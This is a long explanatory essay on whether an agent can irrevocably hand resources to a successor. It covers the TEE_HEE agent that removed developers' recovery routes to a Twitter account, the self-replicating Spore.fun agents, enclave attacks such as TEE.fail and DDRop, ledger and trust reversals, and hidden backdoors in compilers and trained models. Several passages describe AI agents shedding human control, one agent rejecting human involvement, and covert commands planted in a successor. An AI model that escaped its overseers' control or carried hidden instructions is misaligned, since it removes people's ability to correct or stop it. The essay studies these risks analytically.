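In 2024 Nous Research, an AI company, and developers from Teleport and Flashbots tried to close those routes for an AI agent called TEE_HEE, so that it alone would control an Ethereum wallet and an account on Twitter, now X. The wallet was easy, because the program could generate a new private key in the enclave and keep it there. The Twitter account was harder, because the developers already knew its password and Twitter offers several ways to recover an account.

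| Route back to the developers | What the program in the enclave did |
|---|---|
| Password | Chose a new one and kept it in the enclave |
| Recovery email | Linked the account to an email address that it alone controlled |
| Phone number | Removed it from the account |
| Connected apps | Disconnected them, since an approved app can post without the password |
| Open sessions | Logged every device out |

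The program started with the email account, because anyone who can read the email can reset the Twitter password. The developers gave it the login details for an account at Cock.li, a provider that lets people register without a recovery address. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed its password. It then opened Twitter in a browser inside the enclave and worked through the routes in the table. Finally, it got its own token, which let it post every 30 minutes without the browser.

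The program requested an attestation report only after it had changed the passwords, and it put the Twitter account's name in the report. A report naming the account could therefore come only from a program that had already taken over the account. The virtual machine had no remote login, and administrators could only stop it.

The developers deliberately kept a way to regain control. Seven days after launch, the program would print its passwords in a log they could read. TEE_HEE therefore had exclusive control for a week at most, and the surrender was never irrevocable. It could still have supported a bargain that ended within that week.

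They could also unplug the single machine that TEE_HEE ran on. This wouldn't have given them the passwords, but it would have stopped the agent, which would worry a supplier waiting for payment.

TEE_HEE also got its replies from a language model outside the enclave, through a service called OpenRouter. The developers openly relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Anyone who could alter the replies could decide what TEE_HEE posted without knowing any passwords. The companies that ran the email service and Twitter also kept their usual power over the accounts.

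*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by treating the host as the main adversary. Its system lets an agent attach a cryptographic record showing that a model provider sent a particular reply. A call with such a record usually takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The record stops the host from inventing replies, but the observer still has to trust the provider, and the host can still delay or suppress messages selectively. For example, a transferor that hosts an honest successor could deliver the successor's refusals promptly but drop its payments.

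### Agents that breed

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, an enclave network, launched a more ambitious experiment called Spore.fun in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers four months of it. Each agent created its own X login in an enclave, issued a cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing with the money it raised. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create a child with its own wallet and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that fell short had to shut itself down.

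The first agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 2025 only the first agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. An observer of such a handover would want to know whose enclave generated the child's key, because a parent that generated it could have kept a copy.

People kept a good deal of control over these supposedly independent agents. The developers had a kill switch for each agent, and they rewrote the program between generations after automated traders bought up the new tokens as soon as they appeared. X limited how often the agents could post. It also requires accounts that use its developer tools to keep a verified phone number, which is one of the routes to control that TEE_HEE had removed.

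Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, ran identical code, but within two weeks Adam wanted no human involvement in the design of their offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, along with some randomness in the language model. An observer who had checked the measurement and read all the code would have found no difference between the two agents.

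Internet users also found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same insult many times. A transferor could try to influence its successor in the same way, without a key or a hidden command in the program.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine that such a surrender could leave an agent trading after its owner dies, because nobody can extract its keys. The agent would stop if it ran out of money, but anyone could revive it decades later by adding funds to its wallet. Their solution is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, requiring every agent to have a human owner and an heir. An observer relying on the agent's independence would have to count the compulsory owner as a way to override it.

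### Proving that a key is free

Sometimes an observer needs the opposite assurance, that a person can use a key however she likes. Suppose Alice creates her voting key in an enclave that will sign a ballot only if it is a vote for Bob. She can then sell her vote to one of Bob's supporters, who knows that she can't vote for anyone else. Election officials can't detect this by asking her to sign a test message, because the enclave will sign it.

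Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, in *Complete Knowledge*, therefore proposed a stricter test. To pass it, Alice must have had a chance to learn the entire key while producing her proof. They built two versions:

- Alice puts the key into a special enclave program that will show it to her whenever she asks. The enclave signs a report confirming this.
- Alice uses a Bitcoin mining chip, which calculates hashes very quickly, to solve a puzzle within a time limit. The chip accepts only unencrypted data, so solving the puzzle will almost certainly expose the key to her.

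Either test could help a successor show that the transferor hasn't given it a key with hidden restrictions, but neither shows that the successor is the only one with the key. A person who passes has also had a chance to write the key down, so she can't later prove that she has given it up.

*On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a practical attack on a scheme by Kelkar and colleagues. Real hash functions process a long message piece by piece, so different machines can do different parts, but the scheme's security argument treated the hash as one indivisible calculation. An enclave could do the part that involves the key and pass only an intermediate result to Alice's chip, which could use it without exposing the key to her. The paper also proposes modified schemes that avoid the problem.

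The attack concerns hashing, so it appears to affect the mining chip version and not the enclave version. But Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks the enclave hardware can fake the report.

### Can only hardware do this?

TEE_HEE's developers claim that exclusive ownership "is only achievable via TEEs" (enclaves), not multi-party computation, because an owner needs to store secrets and compute with them in private.

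Austgen and colleagues built Liquefaction on enclaves but note that multi-party computation can in principle replace them, though less practically. Kelkar and colleagues also list a committee as one way to encumber a key.

The cryptographers are right in principle, because no person knows a key that a committee creates jointly and signs with in shares. TEE_HEE's developers have a better case in practice, because their program had to run a browser, log in to two websites and change the settings, which would be very slow with multi-party computation.

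An enclave's key can be stolen by breaking into one machine, while a committee's key is safe until enough members collude. The choice between the two methods depends on how hard it is to break into the enclave's machine, and since 2025 researchers have shown that this can be done cheaply.

### What a visit to the server can undo

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that used less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system kernel. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15.

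Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine with Intel's highest trust rating and extracted the key used to authenticate its processor's reports. With that key, they could use a computer with no enclave to sign a report about any program. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest rating.

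A transferor with such a key could cheat before the handover began by generating the successor's private key on an ordinary laptop, keeping a copy, and forging a report that the key came from an enclave. The signatures would lead back to Intel and the measurement would match the source code, so the observer would again see the same evidence from a cheat as from an honest transferor.

Chuang and colleagues also broke the protection of every application that relies on dstack, the software framework that TEE_HEE ran on. TEE_HEE's 2024 report is therefore convincing only if nobody with access to the machine could already do what the researchers did a year later. The attack doesn't suggest that TEE_HEE's developers cheated.

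In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) announced an attack whose parts cost $159, not counting assembly and development. The attacker needs brief, one-time physical access to the server and control of its main software. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

On Intel's TDX, the attacker can start a virtual machine with a backdoor and get a properly signed report with the measurement of a trusted program. The processor signs the false measurement itself, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a signing key. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also read the memory of somebody else's virtual machine without changing its attestation. A transferor could use this to take the key from an honest successor months after the handover. A stricter TDX mode prevents the attacker from reading the memory, but not from getting the false measurement signed.

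Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers with these processors will stay vulnerable while they remain in use.

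Intel and AMD exclude attackers with physical access from their guarantees. This makes sense for the usual customer, who rents a server in a guarded building and mainly worries about hackers, but it's a serious problem for a surrender. The transferor may own the server, keep it in a locked room and have years to work on it undisturbed. If the successor holds $1 million, the transferor might be able to take the money back using a $159 device.

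### Genuine reports about the wrong machine

An observer can also receive a genuine report and still be connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include attestation. An attacker can silently redirect a connection from the legitimate server to a compromised one without forging a report. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

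*TEE Anchor* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that one version of the attack, in which an attacker sits between two connections and reads both, can be stopped by tying the report to the server's certificate, but not by tying it only to a random number. It also argues that redirection is dangerous only if the connection ends at a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes attesting the key for each new connection and holding back sensitive data until the observer's software has checked the attestation.

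An observer can avoid much of the danger by relying on the successor's signatures instead of the connection. If the attestation report contains the successor's public key, the observer can check that the successor signed each promise, and a machine elsewhere can't produce those signatures. The observer could still send confidential information to the wrong machine, though. Signatures also don't help if the transferor has forged the report or extracted the private key.

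### Trusting the building

Since the physical attacks require access to the server, an obvious defence is to put the server where the transferor can't reach it. The observer then has to verify its location, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't include. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run Google's published startup software on a server in a basement. The resulting TDX report looks just like one from Google's data centre.

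Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature to the report. Many servers contain a separate security chip, called a TPM, that records which software the machine started with. In their design, the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its buildings. The observer asks for a report from the enclave and another from the TPM, and checks that both come from the same machine. Without that check, a cheat could run the successor at home and present a TPM report from an uncompromised server in the cloud. They built a version on Google's servers and proved that, under certain assumptions, it prevents this substitution.

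One assumption is that the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues consider this reasonable because a scandal would cost the company far more than it could gain. This argument is convincing for a surrender of $10,000, but less so if billions are at stake, and not at all if the cloud company is the transferor.

There are other ways to vouch for a machine, and each requires trust in somebody new:

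- In an alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular machine is at a particular provider. The observer has to trust the witnesses, and they have to check every processor individually.
- Intel has designed a system in which the host signs a statement that it controls a certain processor. The observer has to trust the host, which might be lying or might later let someone in.
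- Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors that are known to be in secure places. The observer has to trust whoever keeps the list, and that person has to know if a processor moves.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had entry checks beyond a valid attestation report or added them.

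If the observer hosts the machine, the transferor can't reach it, but the observer could extract the key and take the resources. A neutral host avoids this if both sides trust it, though it can still switch the successor off. Both sides also need to know who pays for the server, because that customer can usually shut it down too. At Multichain, for example, one man's cloud account controlled every server.

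Guarded buildings keep out most intruders, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access. The US government can demand records with a national security letter, which normally forbids the company to tell its customer. It issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Such a letter doesn't by itself open an enclave, but it shows that a host can be under orders that the observer never hears about. A government that surrendered resources to a successor on its own territory would have trouble convincing a foreign observer that it couldn't get them back.

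Running the successor on more machines makes it harder to switch off, but if each machine holds the whole key, it also gives a thief more machines to steal the key from. Secret Network, a ledger for private transactions, gave all its validators the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues extracted it by attacking a single node. If ten hosts each have an independent 5% chance of extracting the key, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

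If the ten enclaves instead hold shares of the key, and any six can sign, the chance that at least six hosts extract their shares is about three in a million. Signing takes longer because six machines have to take part. If all ten use the same model of processor, a method that opens one enclave will probably open the others, leaving physical access to six buildings as the only obstacle.

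## Ledgers, escrow agents and courts that can reverse a transfer

The owner of an enclave can tamper with it in private, but nobody can do that to a large public ledger, because thousands of computers keep the same list and would reject an altered copy. A ledger entry is therefore very good evidence that a transfer happened, but weaker evidence that the transfer will last, because the people who run the ledger can agree to move the coins again. Trustees and courts have similar powers over other property.

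### From signature to finality

Suppose the transferor is moving 100 coins on Bitcoin to a new key that the successor has generated. The transfer goes through these steps:

1. The transferor signs an order that moves the 100 coins to the successor's public key, and sends it to the network.
2. Each computer that receives the order checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent the coins. If either check fails, it discards the order.
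3. A miner, one of the operators who compete to add blocks by doing long calculations, includes the order in a new block.
4. Other miners add more blocks after it.

Before step 3, the transferor can still send the same coins to itself by signing a second order. The ledger will accept only one of the two orders, and it may not be the one the observer saw. Even a recorded order can disappear, because Bitcoin's software follows whichever chain of blocks took the most work, and other miners might build a chain that took more work and leaves the order out.

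A rival group quickly becomes unlikely to catch up as blocks accumulate. If it has 10% of the computing power, the chance that it ever catches up from six blocks behind is (0.1/0.9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. With 30% of the power, the chance is (0.3/0.7)⁶, or 0.6%. A group with more than half the power will always catch up eventually. Six blocks take about an hour, so an observer can usually treat the transfer as final by then.

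Ethereum now has a more definite rule for when a block is final. Operators called validators deposit ether, the ledger's currency, and produce the blocks. A block is final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it, which normally takes about 15 minutes. Finalizing a conflicting history would require validators with at least a third of the deposits to vote for both versions, and the software takes deposits away from validators who do that.

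A final ledger entry shows that someone with the old key authorized the transfer and that the old key no longer controls the coins. It doesn't show who holds the new key. If the sender had generated both keys, it would be paying itself, and the entry would look the same.

### When the operators change the rules

Finality protects a transfer only while the computers running the ledger keep following the same rules. In 2016 Ethereum's users changed the rules to undo a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and a thief exploited a flaw in it to drain more than 3.6 million ether, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page on Blockchain.com. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, said that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could decide what to do.

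Developers released software that computers could run to change the ledger at block 1,920,000. On 20 July, when the ledger reached that block, those running it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery program, from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. The total was larger than the theft because it included ether that other people had taken out to keep it from the thief. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) called this an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners had joined.

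The developers overrode the result of the theft with a new rule, leaving the record of it and all the old blocks intact. Linked hashes therefore help protect a ledger's history, but they don't stop a new rule from changing who holds the funds.

Some miners rejected the change and kept running the old rules on a ledger now known as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the ether. But the Ethereum Foundation committed its resources to the changed ledger, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. After a split like this, a successor can still have every coin it received on one ledger, but most people may have moved to the other.

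The operators of Sui, a newer ledger, did something similar in 2025. On 22 May an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators stopped accepting orders from the attacker's addresses, which left the other $162 million frozen.

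The validators then voted on whether to take the money back. The proposal, set out in the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*, was to let a specified address act as the attacker's two addresses for only two transactions, without the attacker's signature. Validators with 90.9% of the stake (the coins that back their votes) voted yes, and the vote closed early. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared the decision to the DAO affair.

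The proposal could have passed with much less support than that. The rules required more than half of the eligible stake to vote yes or no, and yes to beat no, so yes votes from slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have been enough. The validators would still have had to run the new software.

On some ledgers, a small committee can move funds without the holder's consent. Nine of the 12 members of the Security Council of Arbitrum, a ledger built on top of Ethereum, can change its core programs immediately. In April 2026 the council took 30,766 ether from someone who had robbed a service called KelpDAO. According to the council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the members temporarily changed the program that passes orders from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could send an order in another person's name. They used it to move the ether with an order in the thief's name,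 then restored the original program.

All of this happened in a single step, so an observer who read the program the day before or the day after would have found no function for taking other people's coins. Besides reading a ledger's code, an observer therefore has to find out who can change it and how many of them have to agree.

Security researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 ledgers and found that 16 could already freeze users' funds. Another 19 could do so after small changes, according to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. Some of the 16 keep their blacklists in public code or in a program on the ledger, where an observer could look for the successor's address. Others keep them in private configuration files.

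### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Many tokens on these ledgers stand for dollars that a company holds. The company can block any address from moving the tokens without help from the ledger's operators. A token's code may also allow it to be paused, replaced or seized.

Issuers froze tokens after thieves took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the issuer Tether froze 971 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that another issuer, Circle, froze 823 million three minutes later. Tether's total later passed 1.5 billion, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026). The thieves also had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

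Arbitrum's council also intervened again. By early November, it and the two issuers had frozen or seized about 44% of the stolen funds, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

If an issuer freezes a successor's tokens, the transferor doesn't get them back, but the successor can't carry out its policy either. This could happen by accident. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that some of the frozen wallets didn't belong to the hackers.

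Everyone who intervened in these cases wanted to undo a theft, but a surrender can look just like a theft on a ledger, since in both cases a valid signature moves coins to a new key. A transferor that changes its mind could therefore deliberately seek a reversal by falsely claiming that someone had stolen its key and asking the issuer to freeze the successor's tokens. The transferor can make such a claim hard to believe later by announcing the transfer in advance, under its own name, and notifying the issuer in writing.

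The choice of asset and ledger therefore affects how irrevocable a surrender is. A transfer of bitcoin is harder to reverse than a transfer of Circle's tokens, and a transfer of ether is harder to reverse on Ethereum than on Arbitrum. Another vote like the one in 2016 is possible, but it's difficult to imagine most of Ethereum's operators changing the rules because one agent regretted a bargain.

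### Escrow agents, trustees and protectors

Most property isn't on a ledger, and a transferor that wants to give up a house or a bank account usually needs a third party to hold it. An escrow agent does this and releases the property when agreed conditions are met.

Suppose the transferor deposits $1 million in escrow, to be paid to a supplier on delivery. If the escrow agent pays only when both sides sign, the transferor can block payment by refusing to sign. If the agent pays when the transferor confirms that the goods have arrived, the transferor can deny that they have. The agent could inspect the goods itself, but then the supplier depends on the agent's judgment. If the transferor can replace the agent, it can look for one that will do as it asks. The supplier should find out what the agent may do, who gives it instructions and who can replace it.

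The recovered Cetus money went into an arrangement of this sort. Six keys controlled the wallet, and any four could authorize a payment. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two each. Cetus was to propose payments, and OtterSec was to check them against the published plan before signing. The foundation would sign only if one of the others couldn't.

But Cetus and the foundation held four keys between them, enough to pay out the money without the auditor, OtterSec. OtterSec's check was necessary only because they had promised it. Nothing suggests that they broke this promise, but an observer should check how many keys each party holds as well as what the plan says.

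A trust is meant to last longer. The person who sets up an irrevocable trust, called the settlor, can't simply cancel it, but the deed can give someone power over the trustee. In offshore trusts, the holder of that power is often called a protector.

In *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and several other places, lists powers that protectors commonly have. These include vetoing payments, replacing trustees, adding or excluding beneficiaries, and moving the trust to another country's law. The court notes that settlors often have good reasons for appointing a protector. For example, an offshore trustee may be a company that has never met the family.

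A settlor who becomes the trust's protector, or appoints a loyal friend, can keep a great deal of influence. A veto would let the settlor block payments that the successor's policy requires, and a power to replace trustees would let the settlor keep dismissing them until one agrees to return the property.

A careful reading of the deed may not reveal how much power the protector has. The deeds in the Privy Council's case required the protectors' consent to certain decisions but didn't specify the grounds for refusing it. The trustees wanted to divide property worth billions of pounds between two branches of a family, and the protectors thought the division unfair. Two Bermuda courts held that the protectors could consider only whether the trustees' proposal was lawful and reasonable. *The role of protectors in offshore trusts* (Bedell Cristin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Privy Council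 unanimously decided that they could also refuse because they disagreed with the proposal. This made the protectors' veto much stronger without any change to the deeds.

### A legal definition of surrender

The United States taxes large gifts, so its tax authorities need to know when someone has really given something away. A Treasury regulation, *Reg. 25.2511-2 Cessation of Donor's Dominion and Control*, provides a test. A gift is complete once the donor has given up "dominion and control" so fully that he can no longer alter what happens to the property, either to benefit himself or to benefit anyone else. The regulation then deals with some common ways of keeping a little control:

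- If the donor can take the property back, the gift is incomplete.
- If the donor can name new beneficiaries or change their shares, the gift is incomplete to that extent. There is an exception for a power that the donor holds as a trustee and can use only according to a fixed standard.
- If the donor can use a power only with another person's agreement, it still counts as the donor's power unless that person has a substantial interest that the change would harm. Being the trustee is not enough.
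- If the donor can change only when or how the beneficiaries receive the property, the gift is still complete.

In one of the regulation's examples, a donor sets up a trust that may pay him income during his life, and he keeps the right to decide in his will which of his descendants will get the remainder. No part of this gift is complete. If the deed had instead left the remainder to a named person, the whole gift would have been complete when he made it.

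The rule about other people's agreement is especially useful because it covers a transferor that could regain control with help. A trustee or friend with nothing to lose might easily agree to a change, but the observer would not agree to one that broke a promise it was relying on. So a transferor that can undo the handover only with the observer's consent has surrendered control as far as that observer is concerned.

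The rule about timing is too lenient for most bargains. Under it, a gift is complete even if the donor can hold back income for years and have it paid at the end. A supplier who needs the money this month would not accept a transferor having that power.

The regulation also specifies when a transfer takes effect. If a donor hands a signed share certificate to the recipient, the gift is complete that day. If he gives it to his own broker to arrange the transfer, the gift is complete only when the company records the new owner in its books. Until then, he can presumably call it off because the broker works for him, much like a transferor whose signed order is not yet in a block. If he keeps some power over the property, the gift is complete when he gives that power up.

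All this concerns powers that appear in documents. The regulation doesn't help anyone find a power that the donor has hidden.

### Three surrenders that courts didn't accept

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a person who claims to have no control over property is telling the truth. Debtors often make this claim about offshore trusts, and judges rejected it in three well-known cases.

Denyse and Michael Anderson sold investments in products such as talking pet tags. The investments turned out to be part of a Ponzi scheme, and the Andersons' company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. In 1995 the couple had set up an irrevocable trust in the Cook Islands, with themselves and a local company as trustees. Under the deed, a court order against the trust's property counted as an "event of duress", which automatically removed any trustee in the country where the order was made.

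In 1998 a US court ordered the Andersons to bring the money home. They faxed the local trustee to ask for it. The trustee declared an event of duress, removed them and refused. They then told the court that they couldn't comply. The judge didn't believe them, and the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999) upheld his decision for several reasons:

- The Andersons had earlier taken more than $1 million out of the trust to pay their taxes.
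- They were its protectors, and under the deed the protector's written certificate settled whether an event of duress had occurred. They could have certified that none had.
- When the Federal Trade Commission told the court that they were the protectors, they immediately tried to resign. The judges took this as a sign that they knew how much power the position gave them.

The Andersons also had to prove "categorically and in detail" that they could not comply. The judges accepted that a rational person might send millions of dollars abroad and keep no control over the money, but they shared the lower court's skepticism.

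Stephan Lawrence put about $7 million into an offshore trust in January 1991, two months before arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million. Amendments to the deed later excluded him from ever benefiting, and in 1999 the trustees declared the exclusion irrevocable. A lower court called this declaration a "smoke screen", and the Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002) found that he could still appoint trustees, who had complete discretion to make him a beneficiary again. He could therefore appoint people who would give him everything.

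The Eleventh Circuit added that Lawrence would have lost even if he had been telling the truth. He had created the impossibility himself to protect his money from a judgment he expected, so he couldn't use it as an excuse.

Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker, put about $95 million into five New Zealand trusts between 2011 and 2013. He was the settlor, the protector and a beneficiary of each trust. Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017), a summary from the chambers of two barristers who acted against him, explains that he could block the trustees' decisions and dismiss them "with or without cause". The English judge held that Pugachev could use these powers selfishly, and so had never given up the property.

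The judge also held that, if this reading of the deeds was wrong, the trusts were shams, because Pugachev had always intended to keep control and the trustees had gone along with him. The High Court of Justice's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017) considered how people had managed the property. Its headings record that the administration didn't change after the transfers, that staff handled trust and non-trust assets interchangeably, and that people still referred to Pugachev as the owner. An observer can look for the same signs of retained control, for example by checking whether the transferor of a house still chooses the builders and pays the bills.

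The deeds also contained a clause that ended Pugachev's role as protector if creditors made claims against him. According to Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment*, the court treated this as an attempt to make the trusts judgment-proof and refused to accept it. The Andersons' duress clause was similar. If a power lapses only under legal challenge, its holder can still use it the rest of the time, which is when an observer has to worry about it.

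Unlike most observers, judges can also jail the transferor and see whether the money appears. The Andersons spent about six months in custody, and the judge released them while they were still in contempt. Lawrence spent about seven years in jail. The test is inconclusive, because someone who can't return the money and someone determined not to will both stay in jail. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged this difficulty when it told the lower court to release Lawrence if it became clear that he would never give in.

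Such claims sometimes succeed. In a later US case, Arline Grant persuaded a court that she had no control over the assets in offshore trusts, and avoided jail for contempt.

### Trusting the third party instead

When a third party controls the resources, the observer has to consider what that party might gain by breaking the agreement and who could force it to do so. The observer no longer has to find out whether the transferor has a secret copy of a key. A bank, for example, won't give a former customer money just because he remembers his old password.

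Ledgers, escrow agents and courts are easier to investigate than a transferor's secrets. A trust company has an address, a deed the observer can read, and records an auditor can check. The observer may be able to sue it if the agreement gives them that right. The company could also lose other clients by breaking the agreement, which is why Schelling suggested binding oneself through an institution that would go out of business if it renegotiated.

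Reputation protects only a limited amount of property, however. Suppose an escrow agent has a business worth $20 million and would lose it all if anyone discovered that the agent had taken a bribe. If the agent puts the chance of discovery at 50%, it expects a bribe to cost it $10 million and will refuse anything less. A transferor that had deposited $5 million would not offer that much to get it back. But if the agent holds $5 million for each of ten clients, it could collect up to $50 million by betraying them all at once, and would still lose at most its $20 million business. The observer therefore needs to know how much the agent holds in total.

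An auditor can confirm that the money is in the escrow agent's account, but could easily miss an unwritten promise to return it. The observer can reduce the risk of bribery by dividing authority among several independent escrow agents, as with a divided key.

An honest agent may still have to obey a court. After Arbitrum's council took the KelpDAO ether, it let Arbitrum's members vote on whether to release it. Before the members could return the ether, a lawyer named Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, notified them of a US court's restraining order. His clients, who had no part in the original dispute, had won a judgment against North Korea in 2015 and wanted the ether as payment. The members approved the release anyway, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reported that the order would probably block it. A company that challenged the order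 argued that nobody had proved who carried out the theft.

The transferor's creditors may also be able to get a transfer reversed. The claimants in the Pugachev case also asked the judge to set the trusts aside under English insolvency law, which allows this when someone transfers property to put it out of creditors' reach. An observer should therefore find out what the transferor owes. Even if a transferor with large debts gives up all control in good faith, a court could still take the property from the successor.

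Placing the property abroad makes it harder for the transferor's own courts to reach, but the observer may have just as much trouble enforcing the agreement there. Property held abroad can also still be recovered. The Andersons' trustee resisted the Federal Trade Commission for more than four years, but according to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, it handed over $1.2 million in December 2002 to end a lawsuit in the Cook Islands. The FTC (1998) had said the trust held nearly $1.3 million.

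The table shows who could override each of these arrangements, leaving aside anyone with a copy of the successor's key.

| Where the resources are | Who can override the handover | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, or ether on Ethereum | Most of the ledger's operators and users | Adopt new rules, perhaps splitting the ledger |
| Coins on Sui | The validators | Refuse the successor's orders, or vote to move its coins |
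| Ether on Arbitrum | Nine of 12 council members | Change the core programs |
| Dollar tokens | The issuer | Block the successor's address |
| Escrow | The agent, anyone who can instruct or replace it, and courts | Withhold or redirect the payment |
| Irrevocable trust | The trustee, the protector, and courts acting for creditors | Change who benefits, replace the trustee or set the trust aside |

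## Successors that still answer to the agent they replaced

Even if the transferor kept no copy of any key and nobody with an override will use it, the transferor can still get its resources back if the successor returns them when asked. The successor might do so because it contains a hidden command or has made a secret promise. The two might also openly agree later that they would both be better off undoing the handover.

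### Commands that the source code doesn't contain

An observer who reads the successor's source code can still miss a hidden command. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a processor runs, and a rigged compiler can add a command that appears nowhere in the source.

Even if the observer also reads the compiler's source code, a backdoor can stay hidden, as Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explains. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version. An attacker can therefore rig a compiler to add a backdoor when it compiles a certain program, and to add the code for both tricks when it compiles another compiler. The attacker then deletes the malicious lines from the source code, but the rigged compiler still inserts them into every new compiler it builds.

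According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on a real target and could then log in with full privileges and no password. The victims didn't notice even when they examined the machine instructions, because the compiler had also rigged the tool they used to read them. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), he concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that an attacker could do the same with lower-level software, or with the microcode inside a processor, where it would be even harder to detect.

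Checking an enclave's measurement against its source code requires a reproducible build, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets the same bytes. If the hashes match, the transferor didn't add anything on its own machine. But if the transferor and the observer use the same rigged compiler, they get the same rigged program and the hashes still match.

The observer can't check one compiler by comparing its output directly with another's, because different compilers turn the same source into different bytes. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) solves this by compiling twice. To check a compiler A, the observer needs A's source code and an unrelated compiler T.

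1. The observer compiles A's source code with T. The resulting compiler has different bytes from A, but it should behave like A because it has the same source.
2. The observer uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. The observer compares the result with A, bit for bit.

If A does only what its source specifies, the two results should be identical, because compilers that behave alike produce the same output from the same source. If A contains self-copying code that isn't in the source, the second result won't contain that code and the bytes will differ.

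Wheeler's *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC), represented using prover9* sets out the assumptions in a form an automated theorem prover can check. T must translate A's source code correctly, but it can have bugs or backdoors that affect other programs. The source code must describe a compiler that can compile A correctly. If A was built with itself, it must also always give the same output for the same input. Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds exactly to its source code. A mismatch could have a harmless cause, such as a date the compiler inserts, so it doesn't prove an attack.

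The proof doesn't require the program under test to be a compiler, so the observer can put the successor's source code into the second step instead. In Freeman's jointly watched factory, B could bring T so that it wouldn't have to trust A's tools. A could then cheat only if T were rigged against this particular compilation, which is unlikely if B picks an old compiler from a company with no connection to A. B still has to read the source code, because a command hidden in a confusing passage would pass this test. B also needs a processor it trusts.

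### Commands hidden in a trained model

All this assumes that the successor has source code that people can read. A trained model's behavior comes from its weights, which may be billions of numbers that training sets automatically. An observer can use a hash to confirm which weights the successor is using, but not to learn how the model will respond to a message the observer hasn't thought of.

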